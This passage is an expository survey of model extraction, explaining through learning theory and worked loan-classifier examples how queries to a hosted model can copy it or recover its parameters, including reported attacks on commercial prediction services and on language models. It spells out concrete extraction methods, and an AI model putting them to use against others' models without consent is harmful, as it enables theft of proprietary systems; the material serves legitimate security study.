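# Learning a function from examples and extracting it by queries

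## Learning from examples, learning from queries, and copying a model

Model extraction means copying a trained machine-learning model, or recovering its parameters, from its answers to queries. Security researchers study it as a kind of theft, and most of the concepts they use come from computational learning theory, the mathematical study of what an algorithm can work out about an unknown function from samples of its behaviour. That theory is decades older than the business of selling access to models. It applies to extraction because a trained model is a function, and anyone who can send it inputs and read the outputs can use them to learn about that function.

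A company might train a classifier on its records of past loans. The classifier receives a few facts about an applicant (income, debts, years in work) and returns "approve" or "refuse". The company keeps the model on its own servers and charges other lenders a small fee for each answer. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer this arrangement, called machine learning as a service. Customers typically pay per query, and the interface returns outputs without revealing the model's architecture or its parameters, the numbers set by training. Models that run on a customer's own device can be similarly closed. A phone's owner can feed pictures to the phone's image model and read its predictions without access to its internals. Jagielski and Papernot (2020) discuss this case alongside the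 online service in *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'*.

The loan classifier is the target model, and an attacker is anyone who tries to extract it without the company's consent. Other writers call the target a victim, an oracle or a mentor, and the copy a surrogate, a knockoff or a clone. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023) tabulate these synonyms in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive inputs, lists what an attacker needs: an interface that accepts queries, a way to write valid inputs, a large enough budget, visible outputs, and a computer to fit and check the copy.

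### What it means to learn a function

A learner who wants to find the rule behind a set of loan decisions has to assume something about that rule. If a separate coin toss had settled each application, past decisions would not help predict the next one. Learning theorists express the assumption as a function class, a set of functions assumed to contain the target rule. For example, one very small class contains only the rules "approve if income is at least *t*", with one rule for each value of *t*.

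Halfspaces, also called linear classifiers, are a more useful class. A halfspace multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products, and returns +1 if the total reaches some threshold and −1 otherwise. With *d* input numbers, the border between the two answers is a flat surface in *d* dimensions, which is a straight line when *d* is 2 and a plane when *d* is 3.

The learner also needs a notion of which inputs matter. Applicants do not arrive evenly from all possible combinations of income and debt, and the theory represents the pattern of arrivals by a probability distribution *D* over inputs. Random examples are inputs drawn independently from *D*, each with its label *f*(*x*), where *f* is the unknown target. The error of a learned function *h* is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a new input from the same distribution:

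error(*h*) = Pr[*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)], with *x* drawn from *D*.

Under this measure, a mistake about a kind of applicant who never applies does not count. That is reasonable for a lender, but less reasonable for someone who wants to know exactly what is inside a model.

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) used these ingredients to define learning, and later writers named the definition "probably approximately correct", or PAC. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) gives the form now usual. An algorithm PAC-learns a class if, for every target in the class, every distribution *D*, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, it has probability at least 1 − δ of outputting a function with error at most ε, given enough random examples. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, at least 99 runs in 100 should on average produce a rule that misjudges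 no more than 5% of applicants.

The learner needs ε because some kinds of applicant are so rare that a sample of reasonable size will miss them, and only a near-exhaustive search could rule out an exception among them. It needs δ because the sample may be unrepresentative; with very bad luck, a learner might draw the same applicant again and again. The sample complexity of the class is the number of random examples that suffices for a given ε and δ.

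Valiant also required that computing time grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014) uses the term PAC learning more loosely, for the statistical part alone, and treats running time separately. The distinction matters because a set of examples can contain enough information to single out a good rule while the search for that rule is still impractically slow.

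The standard measure of a function class's flexibility is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every possible labelling of those inputs, some function in the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter.

For a single applicant who earns 40,000 dollars, an income threshold of 30,000 approves and a threshold of 50,000 refuses, so the class of threshold rules can produce both labellings and shatters the set. If a second applicant earns 60,000, no threshold rule approves the poorer applicant and refuses the richer one, so the class cannot produce all four labellings. The same is true of any other pair, so the VC dimension is 1. The class of rules of the form "approve if income lies between *a* and *b*" has VC dimension 2. It can shatter two applicants but never three, since no interval contains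 the lowest and highest incomes but not the one between them.

In both cases the dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters, but the two can differ. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a class built from sine waves that has one adjustable parameter, the frequency, and infinite VC dimension. For a suitably chosen set of points of any size, a wave that oscillates fast enough can fit any labelling.

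So far every label has followed some function in the class, which theorists call the realizable case. Real records seldom satisfy this condition. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give the example of two papayas that have the same colour and softness but taste different. Likewise, if one of two borrowers with identical application forms repays and the other defaults, no function of the form can be right about both. With such noisy labels, the learner can only aim for an error no more than ε above that of the best function in the class, a goal known as agnostic learning. In a milder kind of noise, there is still a true function, but each label is flipped independently with some fixed probability below one half.

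This difference matters for copying because an attacker who learns from the company's classifier may get cleaner labels than the company had. The company's loan records were noisy, but the classifier it trained on them is, in the simplest case, a fixed function that returns the same verdict on the same form every time. However, if the attacker uses a class of models that does not contain the target model, every copy in that class will have some error, even when the answers are perfectly consistent. The owner can also deliberately add noise by altering some of the answers.

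### Three ways of getting labels

Random examples are the most passive source. The learner cannot choose which examples it gets from the distribution, just as a junior loan officer cannot choose which files cross the desk.

A more active learner starts with a pool of unlabelled inputs and chooses which ones to have labelled. This is one form of active learning, and it suits cases where inputs are easy to get but labels are not, for instance when each label takes an hour of an expert's time. In a variant, inputs arrive one at a time, and the learner decides immediately whether to have each one labelled. The inputs still come from the distribution, so an attacker who works this way needs a stock of in-distribution data, meaning inputs of the kind the company trained its model on and means it to be used on. In this example, those are realistic loan applications.

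The third source, the membership query, drops that restriction. The learner chooses any input and asks for the function's value there. The name comes from set theory, because the learner is asking whether *x* belongs to the set of inputs that the function labels 1. The loan classifier will classify even an impossible applicant, such as one with no income and 900 years of employment, provided the form accepts the numbers. A human expert would find a long series of such forms awkward and perhaps meaningless to judge, but software can process them without difficulty. This is one reason why membership queries are well suited to querying models, even though they can be impractical with human teachers.

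Valiant's 1984 paper already included both learning from examples and learning from queries. The learner had two routines: EXAMPLES, which returned random inputs on which the target was true, and ORACLE, which reported whether the target was true of an input the learner supplied. Valiant suggested that the oracle might be a human expert, a database of past observations or a deduction system. A commercial prediction service can reasonably be described as such an oracle too.

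A learner that can invent inputs may or may not be able to choose them based on earlier answers. Queries chosen this way are called adaptive. An attacker who writes ten thousand artificial applications in advance and submits them in one batch is making non-adaptive membership queries. In either case, the query complexity is the number of queries needed to reach a given error with a given confidence, the counterpart of sample complexity.

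### Extraction as an experiment

These terms make it possible to define extraction as precisely as learning. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, defined it as an experiment with four steps.

1. The experiment fixes a function class *F*, a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The attacker knows what *F* is.
2. A server holds one function *f*\* from the class and keeps secret which one it is.
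3. The attacker sends an input *x* of any kind and receives *f*\*(*x*). This may happen at most *q* times, and each input may depend on the answers so far.
4. The attacker outputs a function as the copy, and succeeds if the copy's error is at most ε.

An attack works against the class with confidence γ if it succeeds with probability at least γ for every function in the class that the server might hold. A method that can copy only some of these functions does not count. The probability is over the attacker's own random choices, because there is no longer a random sample.

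The experiment resembles PAC learning, with ε again as the tolerance and γ in place of 1 − δ. It differs in the source of labels and the measure of error. An attacker who invents inputs may know nothing about the distribution *D*, so error under *D* is not always the natural measure. For functions of *n* bits, one can instead use the share of all possible inputs on which the copy and the target disagree. For halfspaces, Chandrasekaran and colleagues use the distance between the two lists of weights after scaling each to length 1. The scaling is necessary because doubling every weight (and the threshold, if there is one) changes no answer.

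The definition idealises the attack in three ways. It assumes the attacker knows the model's class, whereas a real customer of a prediction service may not know whether the service uses a neural network or a set of decision trees. It counts queries but sets no limit on computing time. It also assumes that the server answers every query correctly and does not look for suspicious patterns, such as repeated queries about nine-hundred-year careers.

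Still, the experiment is useful because it requires a report of a successful extraction to give both *q* and ε. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, objects to studies that report only the quality of the final copy, because this can hide whether a technique saved ten queries or millions.

### Accuracy, fidelity and parameters

People who want a copy of a model can have different aims, which earlier work often did not distinguish. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) separated these aims in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*.

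Accuracy is how often the copy gives the true answer, here whether the applicant repaid. Fidelity is how often it agrees with the target model, including when the target is wrong. Suppose the target and the copy are each right about 90% of applicants. If they err on the same people, they always agree and fidelity is 100%. If they err on entirely different people, they disagree about 20% of all applicants and fidelity is 80%. A copy that is right about 95% of applicants is more accurate than the target, but it can agree with the target on at most 95% of them, because it must be right about at least 5% that the target gets wrong.

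Jagielski and Papernot illustrate this with three lines drawn through a scatter of points. The first is the target model's boundary, which puts four points on the wrong side. The second runs at a slightly different angle but sorts every point as the target does, including the four errors, so it has high fidelity. The third sorts every point correctly, so it is more accurate but has lower fidelity. Which copy is better depends on the attacker's motive. An attacker who wants to stop paying the fee would take the accurate one. An attacker preparing a further attack, such as searching for inputs that the company's model misclassifies or for traces of the people whose records it was trained on, needs the faithful one.

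As Oliynyk and colleagues note, fidelity can be measured without knowing the correct answers, because the copy is compared with the target. But the comparison covers only some set of inputs, and a test on ordinary inputs can miss differences elsewhere. *SoK* gives the example of a decision tree with branches that no test input reaches. A copy could disagree with the target on every input that reaches such a branch and still score perfectly. The strictest form of fidelity is functional equivalence, in which the copy and target agree on every possible input, natural or not.

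In parameter recovery, the most literal goal, the attacker wants the weights themselves. For neural networks, the discussion mostly concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant to each sum and, except usually in the last layer, replaces every negative result with zero. The network computes a piecewise linear function, meaning that flat borders divide the input space into regions and the output changes linearly with the input within each region.

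No one can recover the exact parameters of such a network from its answers alone, because many different sets of parameters give the same answers. Each unit in a layer computes one of the weighted sums. Doubling a unit's constant and all the weights that lead into it, then halving the weights that lead out of it, leaves the network's output unchanged. So does swapping two units in a layer or adding a unit that never affects the output. Jagielski and colleagues therefore don't treat exact extraction as a realistic goal. When researchers speak of recovering a network's parameters, they mean recovery up to changes of this kind, which gives a network functionally equivalent to the target.

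### What an answer contains

How much an attacker learns from one query depends on the form of the answer. The barest form is the hard label, which gives only the chosen class: "refuse". Many services return probabilities as well, say 88% for "refuse" and 12% for "approve". Behind these lie the logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class before it turns them into probabilities. The conversion uses a formula called softmax, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total:

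probability of class *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ), where the *z* are the logits.

Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 5 and 3, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Probabilities therefore contain slightly less information than logits. A hard label contains much less, since the label is "refuse" whether its probability is 51% or 99.9%. Other outputs fall in between, such as the top label with its score, or scores for only the few most likely classes. A language model's output can take the same forms, with one logit for each word or word fragment that might come next.

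Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, whether or not the other model's owner permits it. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. An attacker who collects answers from the loan classifier and fits a new model to them is using the same technique on someone else's model.

### Four views of learning and extraction

Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated practical extraction attacks in 2016. Chandrasekaran and colleagues later argued that an algorithm that learns by membership queries is already an extraction attack, so anyone allowed to query a model can copy it if it comes from a class learnable in this way. Another view is that the target model saves the attacker little more than the work of labelling, since the attacker must still find suitable inputs and train a model on them. Others emphasize how much queries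 can help a learner. Servedio reports that some function classes have efficient learning algorithms that use membership queries, but none so far that use random examples alone. This suggests that people who can query a model might be able to copy it even when people who only watch it work cannot. Some functions may be hard to learn either way. Valiant raised this possibility at the outset, remarking that a good cipher is easy to compute but, if it is as secure as cryptographers believe, infeasible to learn even from inputs the learner chooses.

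## The view that a learnable model can always be extracted

If an algorithm can learn every function in a class, then anyone who can query a model from that class can copy it. A learning algorithm needs labelled examples, but it works equally well wherever the labels come from. An attacker can therefore get the labels by querying the target model and run the algorithm unchanged.

### From a learner to a copy

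Suppose an algorithm PAC-learns a class *F* and needs *m* random examples for a given ε and δ, and suppose the target model *f*\* belongs to *F*. The attack then has four steps.

1. The attacker chooses ε and δ and works out *m*.
2. The attacker draws *m* inputs independently from *D*, the distribution on which the copy has to work.
3. The attacker sends each input to the target model and records the answer.
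4. The attacker runs the learner on the *m* labelled inputs and keeps the function *h* that it outputs.

The labelled inputs in step 4 have the same distribution as a sample of random examples of *f*\*. The PAC guarantee covers every target in the class and every distribution, so it applies here. With probability at least 1 − δ, *h* disagrees with the target on at most a fraction ε of inputs from *D*, so its fidelity is at least 1 − ε. The attack takes *m* queries, the learner's computing time, and the effort of obtaining the inputs.

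The copy's error is also bounded, because the copy can be wrong only where the target is wrong or where the two disagree. If the target misclassifies 10% of applicants and the copy disagrees with it on at most 5%, the copy misclassifies at most 15%.

To copy the lender's income threshold, for example, the attacker submits *m* realistic applications and uses the lowest approved income as the copy's threshold. The copy then errs only on applicants whose incomes lie between the true threshold and that lowest approved income. These applicants make up more than 5% of all applicants only if all *m* applications missed the band of incomes just above the true threshold that contains 5% of applicants. The chance of that is 0.95 to the power *m*, which falls just below 1% when *m* is 90. So 90 queries are enough for ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01.

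The same reasoning applies to copying with permission. Boix-Adserà (2024), in *Towards a theory of model distillation*, defines "PAC-distillation", which also measures the copy's error against the source model on inputs from *D*, but the distiller receives the model itself, including its weights. Since a distiller can ignore the weights and use only the labels, distillation is possible whenever PAC learning is. The weights can help a great deal, though. For countable classes in which perfect distillation is possible, Boix-Adserà proves that a number of examples proportional to log(1/δ)/ε is enough, however large the classes are. This theorem does not apply to an attacker who sees only the model's answers.

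### From a query learner to an attack

The argument is even more direct for learners that choose their own inputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues state in their Observation 1 that if an algorithm learns a class by membership queries, with query complexity *q*(ε, δ), then an attack can extract any function in the class to within ε, with confidence 1 − δ, using *q*(ε, δ) queries.

The proof uses the learner as the attacker. In the extraction experiment, the server answers each input *x* with *f*\*(*x*), as a membership oracle does. The learner therefore behaves identically in both settings and outputs a function with error at most ε with the same probability. The attack needs no more queries than the learner does, and the attacker does not need to know *D*, provided the measure of error does not depend on it.

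By Observation 1, every algorithm for learning by membership queries, including those for some kinds of decision tree, is also an attack on any service that hosts a model of the kind the algorithm learns. A similar argument works for other kinds of query. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, treat a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of *T* symbols from an alphabet of size *O*. The attacker supplies the opening of a sequence and receives a random continuation, much as a chatbot's user does. The distribution has rank *S* if, at every position, the probability of each continuation is a weighted sum of *S* numbers computed from the opening.

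At each position, their algorithm finds a small set of openings whose continuations can stand in for all the others, and learns how to update the weights after each new symbol. A correction at every step stops small errors from compounding over the sequence. The number of queries and the running time are polynomial in *S*, *O*, *T* and 1/η. With probability at least 1 − η, the copy is within η of the target in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The copy can then generate text without further queries. The bound is useful only when the rank is small, and Liu and Moitra present low-rank models as a simplified setting for analysis, not as a description of commercial systems.

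This argument does not depend on how the owner hides the model. Aaronson (2011), in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money*, considers an extreme form of protection, in which a vendor sells a program as a quantum state. Quantum states cannot in general be copied, so a buyer might be able to run the program without being able to duplicate it. But if the program's function is learnable from its inputs and outputs, the buyer can run the program, learn the function and write it down as ordinary software. Aaronson remarks that copy-protecting such software is impossible "for trivial reasons", and *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (2020) repeats the point.

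Aaronson also showed the other half of the result, assuming that vendors, buyers and pirates all have access to a certain quantum oracle, a black box that performs fixed quantum operations. A vendor can then protect every family of functions that a quantum computer cannot efficiently learn, at least against pirates who try to more than double their stock of working programs. *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection* (2020) reached a similar conclusion with a classical oracle. Learnability is the only obstacle to protection in these settings. This does not fully carry over to settings without such an oracle. The same paper notes that an impossibility result by Ananth and La Placa rules out a scheme that is secure for arbitrary programs.

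### What the argument assumes

The attacker has to know the class to choose a learner. If the lender approves incomes between *a* and *b*, an attacker who assumes a single threshold will get the richest applicants wrong. In practice a shortlist of classes may be enough. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes an "extract-and-test" approach, in which the attacker collects one set of answers from the target, fits a copy from each candidate class to some of them, and tests the copies on the rest. Tramèr and colleagues used this method to work out details that Amazon had not documented, such as how its service encoded categories and handled missing values.

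The class also has to contain the target. If the target's border is curved and the best halfspace disagrees with it on 8% of applicants, no number of queries will bring a halfspace copy's error below 8%. An attacker who wants a cheap substitute might accept that error, but one who needs functional equivalence could not.

The guarantee from random examples holds only for the distribution that supplied the inputs. If the true income threshold is $30,000 and an attacker with no realistic applications draws incomes uniformly between zero and $1 million, an error of 5% corresponds to a band $50,000 wide. The copy's threshold could then be almost $80,000, and the copy would wrongly refuse a large share of real applicants. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) therefore distinguishes data-based extraction, in which the attacker has the original training data or a substitute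 for it, from data-free extraction, in which the attacker generates inputs and refines them using the target's answers.

Efficiency matters most, because without it almost any model would count as learnable. A model with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each is one of at most 2³²⁰⁰⁰ functions. By a standard bound for finite classes, any function in the class *F* that fits (ln |*F*| + ln(1/δ))/ε random examples has error at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 444,000 examples. Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per query in 2016, so the labels would cost about 44 dollars at that price. But no computer could check 2³²⁰⁰⁰ candidates one by one, so the attack is impractical unless the class has structure that a faster algorithm can use.

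Some classes may offer no such shortcut. Jagielski and colleagues cite a proof by Das and colleagues that, for deep networks with random weights, learners using only statistical queries need a number of samples that grows exponentially with depth. Statistical queries are estimates of averages over the examples. According to Jagielski and colleagues, most extraction methods based on learning would be similarly inefficient.

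Finally, the answers have to be truthful. If the server alters some of them, the guarantee no longer holds unless the learner can tolerate that kind of noise.

### Why extraction does not show that a class is learnable

A single successful extraction is weak evidence that the target's class is learnable. For example, an "attacker" who makes no queries and always outputs the rule "approve if income is at least 30,000 dollars" will perfectly copy a lender who happens to use that rule. The formal definition therefore requires an attack to work against every function in the class. A less artificial attack could likewise succeed because its target is one of the easy members of a hard class. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks that no one can extract faithfully without a number of queries exponential in their depth, and conclude that any efficient method for exact extraction must make assumptions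 that exclude such cases.

Even an attack that works on a whole class may depend on queries that a learner from random examples cannot make. The class of language models that Liu and Moitra study includes all hidden Markov models with few states. In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes at random at each step and determines the probabilities of the next symbol. Such models can encode noisy parities, which are bits that indicate whether an unknown subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones, but are flipped some fraction of the time. Theorists believe that no efficient algorithm can learn noisy parities from random samples, but an attacker who chooses the openings that the models continue can still extract the models efficiently.

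The converse does hold for membership queries, almost by definition, because an attack that works on every function in a class is itself an algorithm that learns the class by queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues therefore describe the two tasks as equivalent, but they assume that an answer contains only a label, and many real services return more than that.

### Solving for the parameters of a linear model

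Linear regression is the simplest case. The model returns a number, computed as

*f*(*x*) = *a*₀ + *a*₁*x*₁ + … + *a*_d *x*_d,

and the attacker wants the *d* + 1 parameters. Every answer gives one linear equation in those unknowns, so *d* + 1 suitable queries determine them all.

For example, a lender's model might set a credit limit from income and debts, so *d* is 2. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. The attacker queries the model about three applicants.

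| Income | Debts | Credit limit returned |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 12 |
| 60 | 10 | 18 |
| 40 | 20 | 7 |

The first two applicants differ only in income. An extra 20 of income raises the limit by 6, so *a*₁ = 0.3. The first and third differ only in debts, and an extra 10 of debt lowers the limit by 5, so *a*₂ = −0.5. Putting these values into the first row gives 12 = *a*₀ + 12 − 5, so *a*₀ = 5. The attacker now has the formula and can compute the limit for any applicant.

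The queries must be independent. If the third applicant had an income of 80 and debts of 10, the answer would be 24, which the attacker could already work out from the first two answers, and the effect of debts would still be unknown. With two inputs, the three points must not lie on one line. In general, the lists (1, *x*₁, …, *x*_d) must be linearly independent, which randomly chosen inputs almost always satisfy. In the terms of the extraction experiment, Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe this as an attack with error 0, confidence 1 and *d* + 1 queries. This is stronger than any PAC learning guarantee, since the copy is right about every input and the attacker needs no realistic data.

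Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no decisions, looks harder because its output is not linear. It computes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability:

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*x* + β)),

where *w* is the list of weights, *w*·*x* is the weighted sum of the inputs and β is a constant. But the attacker knows the conversion and can reverse it:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *w*·*x* + β.

An answer of 88% becomes about 2, and an answer of 50% becomes 0. Each answer is then a linear equation again, and *d* + 1 of them are enough. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the attacker can choose all the inputs in advance and send them in a single batch. The number of queries also does not depend on how much data the owner used, so a model trained on a million loan records takes as many queries to copy as one trained on a thousand, if both have the same inputs.

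When they tried this on logistic regressions trained on public data sets, they needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the target on every tested input, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion.

With more than two classes, the equations are not linear and have no direct solution, but the attacker can fit the parameters numerically. For one softmax model with 530 parameters, 530 queries gave a copy that agreed with the target on all tested inputs. Neural networks were harder to copy because the fitting can settle on parameters that are only locally optimal. For a network with one hidden layer and 2,225 parameters, a copy made with 2,225 queries agreed with the target on 98.7% of test inputs, and one made with 11,125 queries agreed on 99.96%. Later researchers recovered one-layer networks exactly, first by assuming access to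 the network's gradients and then by estimating the gradients from its answers, as *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) recounts.

### The attacks on commercial services in 2016

Tramèr and colleagues also tested their methods on two online services of the time, Amazon Machine Learning and BigML. They attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts. Both services returned confidence scores with their labels and accepted queries with some inputs left blank.

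| Service and model | Training data | Queries | Time | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, logistic regression | Circles (synthetic points) | 278 | 28 seconds | $0.03 |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Iris (flower measurements) | 644 | 68 seconds | $0.07 |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Digits (handwritten numerals) | 650 | 70 seconds | $0.07 |
| Amazon, logistic regression | Adult (census records) | 1,485 | 149 seconds | $0.15 |
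| BigML, decision tree | German Credit (loan records) | 1,150 | 631 seconds | Set by the model's owner |
| BigML, decision tree | Steak Survey (opinion poll) | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds | Set by the model's owner |

In every case the copy matched the target on all tested inputs. The attackers spent most of their time waiting for the services to reply. Amazon's default settings sorted each numerical input into bins before applying the regression, so the attackers first had to find the edges of the bins by varying one input at a time until the output changed. This is why the Circles model took 278 queries despite having only two inputs.

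Decision trees needed a different method. A tree applies a series of tests to an applicant, such as "is income above 40,000 dollars?", until the applicant reaches an endpoint called a leaf, which has a label and a confidence score. The score jumps from leaf to leaf rather than varying smoothly, so there are no equations to solve. Tramèr and colleagues used the score to identify the leaf. Starting from one application, they changed one input at a time and searched for the values at which the score changed. Each change revealed a test and led to another leaf, which they could explore in the same way.

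Queries with blanks made this quicker. If a test needed an input the attacker had left blank, BigML returned the result for that point in the tree, so the attacker could work down from the first test. For the German Credit tree, this cut the number of queries from 1,722 to 1,150. Blanks also helped when several leaves had the same label and score. The Steak Survey tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score, and without blanks the copy agreed with it on only 92% of test inputs.

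These attacks used outputs richer than the bare labels of classical learning theory. When Tramèr and colleagues used only hard labels, extraction took more queries but remained possible. For two-class linear models they used an earlier method by Lowd and Meek, which repeatedly halves the gap between two inputs with different labels until it reaches the border. Enough border points determine the whole border. This took about 2,050 queries on average, about 50 times as many as solving equations. Another method, which repeatedly retrained a copy and queried the inputs whose predicted labels were least certain, needed 827 queries on average to match the target on over 99% of tested inputs. For neural networks, labels alone gave 99.2% agreement on test inputs after an average of 108,200 queries, and the researchers doubted that this would be cheaper than paying for the service legitimately.

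### Halfspaces from labels alone

Chandrasekaran and colleagues returned to linear models with hard labels and tried a newer algorithm from the literature on learning by queries. At each step, the algorithm approximates the version space, the set of all halfspaces consistent with the answers so far. It then constructs an input whose label will shrink this set quickly, whichever label comes back.

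Their largest target was a halfspace with 64 inputs, trained on images of handwritten digits. The algorithm recovered it with 900 queries, and the copy's scaled weights were within a distance of 0.0001 of the target's. At Amazon's price, those queries would cost 9 cents. With scores, solving equations would have taken about 65 queries, so withholding the scores made the attack about 14 times as expensive, but the cost was still trivial. In repeated runs, the computation always took less than two minutes.

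A distance of 0.0001 means the two borders meet at an angle of about 0.0001 radians. If inputs were spread evenly in all directions, the copy and the target would disagree on about 3 in 100,000 of them. The share could be larger if many real inputs lay close to the border. The experiment met all the conditions of the argument, because every answer was truthful and the attacker knew that the target was a halfspace. The targets ran on the researchers' own computer, so the 9 cents is an estimate from a price list.

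### One explanation in place of many answers

Some lenders give refused applicants a counterfactual explanation, which is the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, such as a slightly higher income. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) proves that one such explanation can reveal the entire border of a linear classifier. One ordinary query then shows which side of the border means "approve". The result also covers logistic regression.

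Whether one explanation is enough depends on how the lender measures the size of a change. Suppose the lender approves applicants when 2 × income − debts is at least 3, with both amounts in tens of thousands of dollars, and refuses someone with an income of 1 and debts of 4. If the lender uses straight-line distance, the nearest point on the border is an income of 3 and debts of 3. The shortest path to a flat border meets it at a right angle, so the change (+2 for income, −1 for debts) has the same proportions as the hidden weights. Applying those weights to the new point gives the threshold, 2 × 3 − 3 = 3, so the attacker has the whole rule.

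Suppose the lender instead measures distance by adding up the sizes of the individual changes. The smallest change that reaches the border is then to raise income by 2.5 and leave debts alone. This shows that the border passes through an income of 3.5 and debts of 4, and that income has at least as much weight as debts, but many lines fit both facts. The general condition is that the distance measure be a differentiable norm, meaning roughly that the set of points at a fixed distance from the applicant has no corners. Straight-line distance satisfies this, since those points form a circle or sphere. The sum of the changes and the size of the largest single change do not. For such measures, Otto and colleagues give a method that typically uses *d* + 1 explanations to find enough independent points on the border.

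They assume that each explanation gives the exact smallest change and that inputs can take any numerical value. A real lender might round the figures, suggest only changes that an applicant could make, or use inputs with no values in between, such as employment type. However, linear models are common in fields where people expect explanations. Otto and colleagues note that banking regulation often favours these models because they are easy to interpret.

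*From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) presents attacks that use counterfactual explanations to reconstruct a tree-based model, producing a copy that agrees with the target on every possible input. The paper evaluates an attack by comparing its worst-case query count with that of the best strategy available to someone who already knows the target, as Vidal and Ferry explain in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

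## The view that extraction saves an attacker little beyond labels

The argument that a PAC learner can also serve as an attack accounts for the number of queries but not for the difficulty of getting realistic inputs, such as the loan applications a rival lender would need. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that attackers who lack such data have a much harder task. On their account, most attacks in the literature succeed because the attacker starts with in-distribution data, so the target model only provides labels that the attacker could have paid people to produce.

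### What a model costs to build and to copy

The cost of a classifier has three parts: collecting examples, labelling them, and training. For someone who starts from scratch with *n* examples, the bill is

*n* × (price of an input + price of a label) + training.

An attacker who needs the same *n* inputs pays

*n* × (price of an input + price of a query) + training.

Extraction saves *n* × (price of a label − price of a query). It therefore saves money only if a query costs less than a label from a person, and it can never save more than the total cost of labelling. Shafran and colleagues think attackers have little incentive to extract models for this saving, because ordinary labels are cheap.

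Their worked example is CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and lorries. Human labels for the whole set cost about 2,400 dollars at Amazon's price, or 4 cents an image, and about 2,000 dollars at Google's. An attack that uses no real images may send the target about 20 million synthetic ones, so it costs less than Amazon's labellers only if a query costs less than 2,400/20,000,000 = 0.00012 dollars. An attack that needs only 3,000 real images breaks even at 2,400/3,000 = 0.80 dollars a query, several thousand times as much.

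At the 2016 price of Amazon's prediction service, 20 million answers would cost 2,000 dollars. The attacker would save 400 dollars compared with using Amazon's labellers and nothing compared with using Google's.

The calculation counts only the cost of labels, so it understates what the synthetic attack saves and overstates what the attack with real images saves. An attacker who invents every image also avoids collecting 60,000 real ones. If collecting them would have cost another 10,000 dollars, the break-even price would rise to 0.00062 dollars a query. The attacker with 3,000 real images had to get them somewhere, and could have paid people 120 dollars to label them. Whether 3,000 human labels would train an equally good model depends on how much more information the target's answers contain than a person's.

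### A target with two unrelated parts

An attacker who queries the target on whatever inputs are available, rather than collecting realistic ones, may fail to learn how it behaves on real inputs. Shafran and colleagues show why with a linear example. A target can follow one linear rule in the region where its real inputs lie and a different rule everywhere else, so answers to queries outside that region give no information about the target's behaviour inside it.

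Suppose the earlier credit-limit formula, 5 + 0.3 × income − 0.5 × debts (in thousands of dollars), holds only for incomes below $500,000. Above that, the lender's model returns 20 + 0.1 × income + 0.2 × debts. An attacker who has no real applications sends three invented ones.

| Income | Debts | Credit limit returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 120 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 220 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 140 |

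Three equations in three unknowns give the attacker the second formula exactly. For an ordinary applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 10, this formula gives a limit of 26, but the true limit is 12. More queries about millionaires would not help. Equation-solving fails here because no single formula governs all the inputs.

Shafran and colleagues built the same thing with neural networks. Their hybrid target first checks whether an input resembles its training data. If so, it returns the real model's output, and otherwise it returns the output of a different function. A customer with genuine inputs gets a working classifier that is slightly less accurate on the real task. An attacker with unfamiliar inputs collects labels that are consistent but come from the wrong function.

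This design separates two explanations for a good copy that ordinary experiments mix together. The attacker may have used a clever query policy, or method of choosing what to send, or its pool of inputs may have resembled the target's training data, in which case almost any policy would have worked. The hybrid target prevents unfamiliar inputs from helping by accident. Shafran and colleagues found that access to in-distribution data mattered more to the result than the query policy did, so they want researchers to measure a policy's contribution separately from the attacker's prior knowledge.

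The hybrid is an artificial target, though. It proves that answers to strange inputs *need not* carry information about ordinary ones. Whether they do for a network trained in the usual way is an empirical question.

### How close the attacker's data has to be

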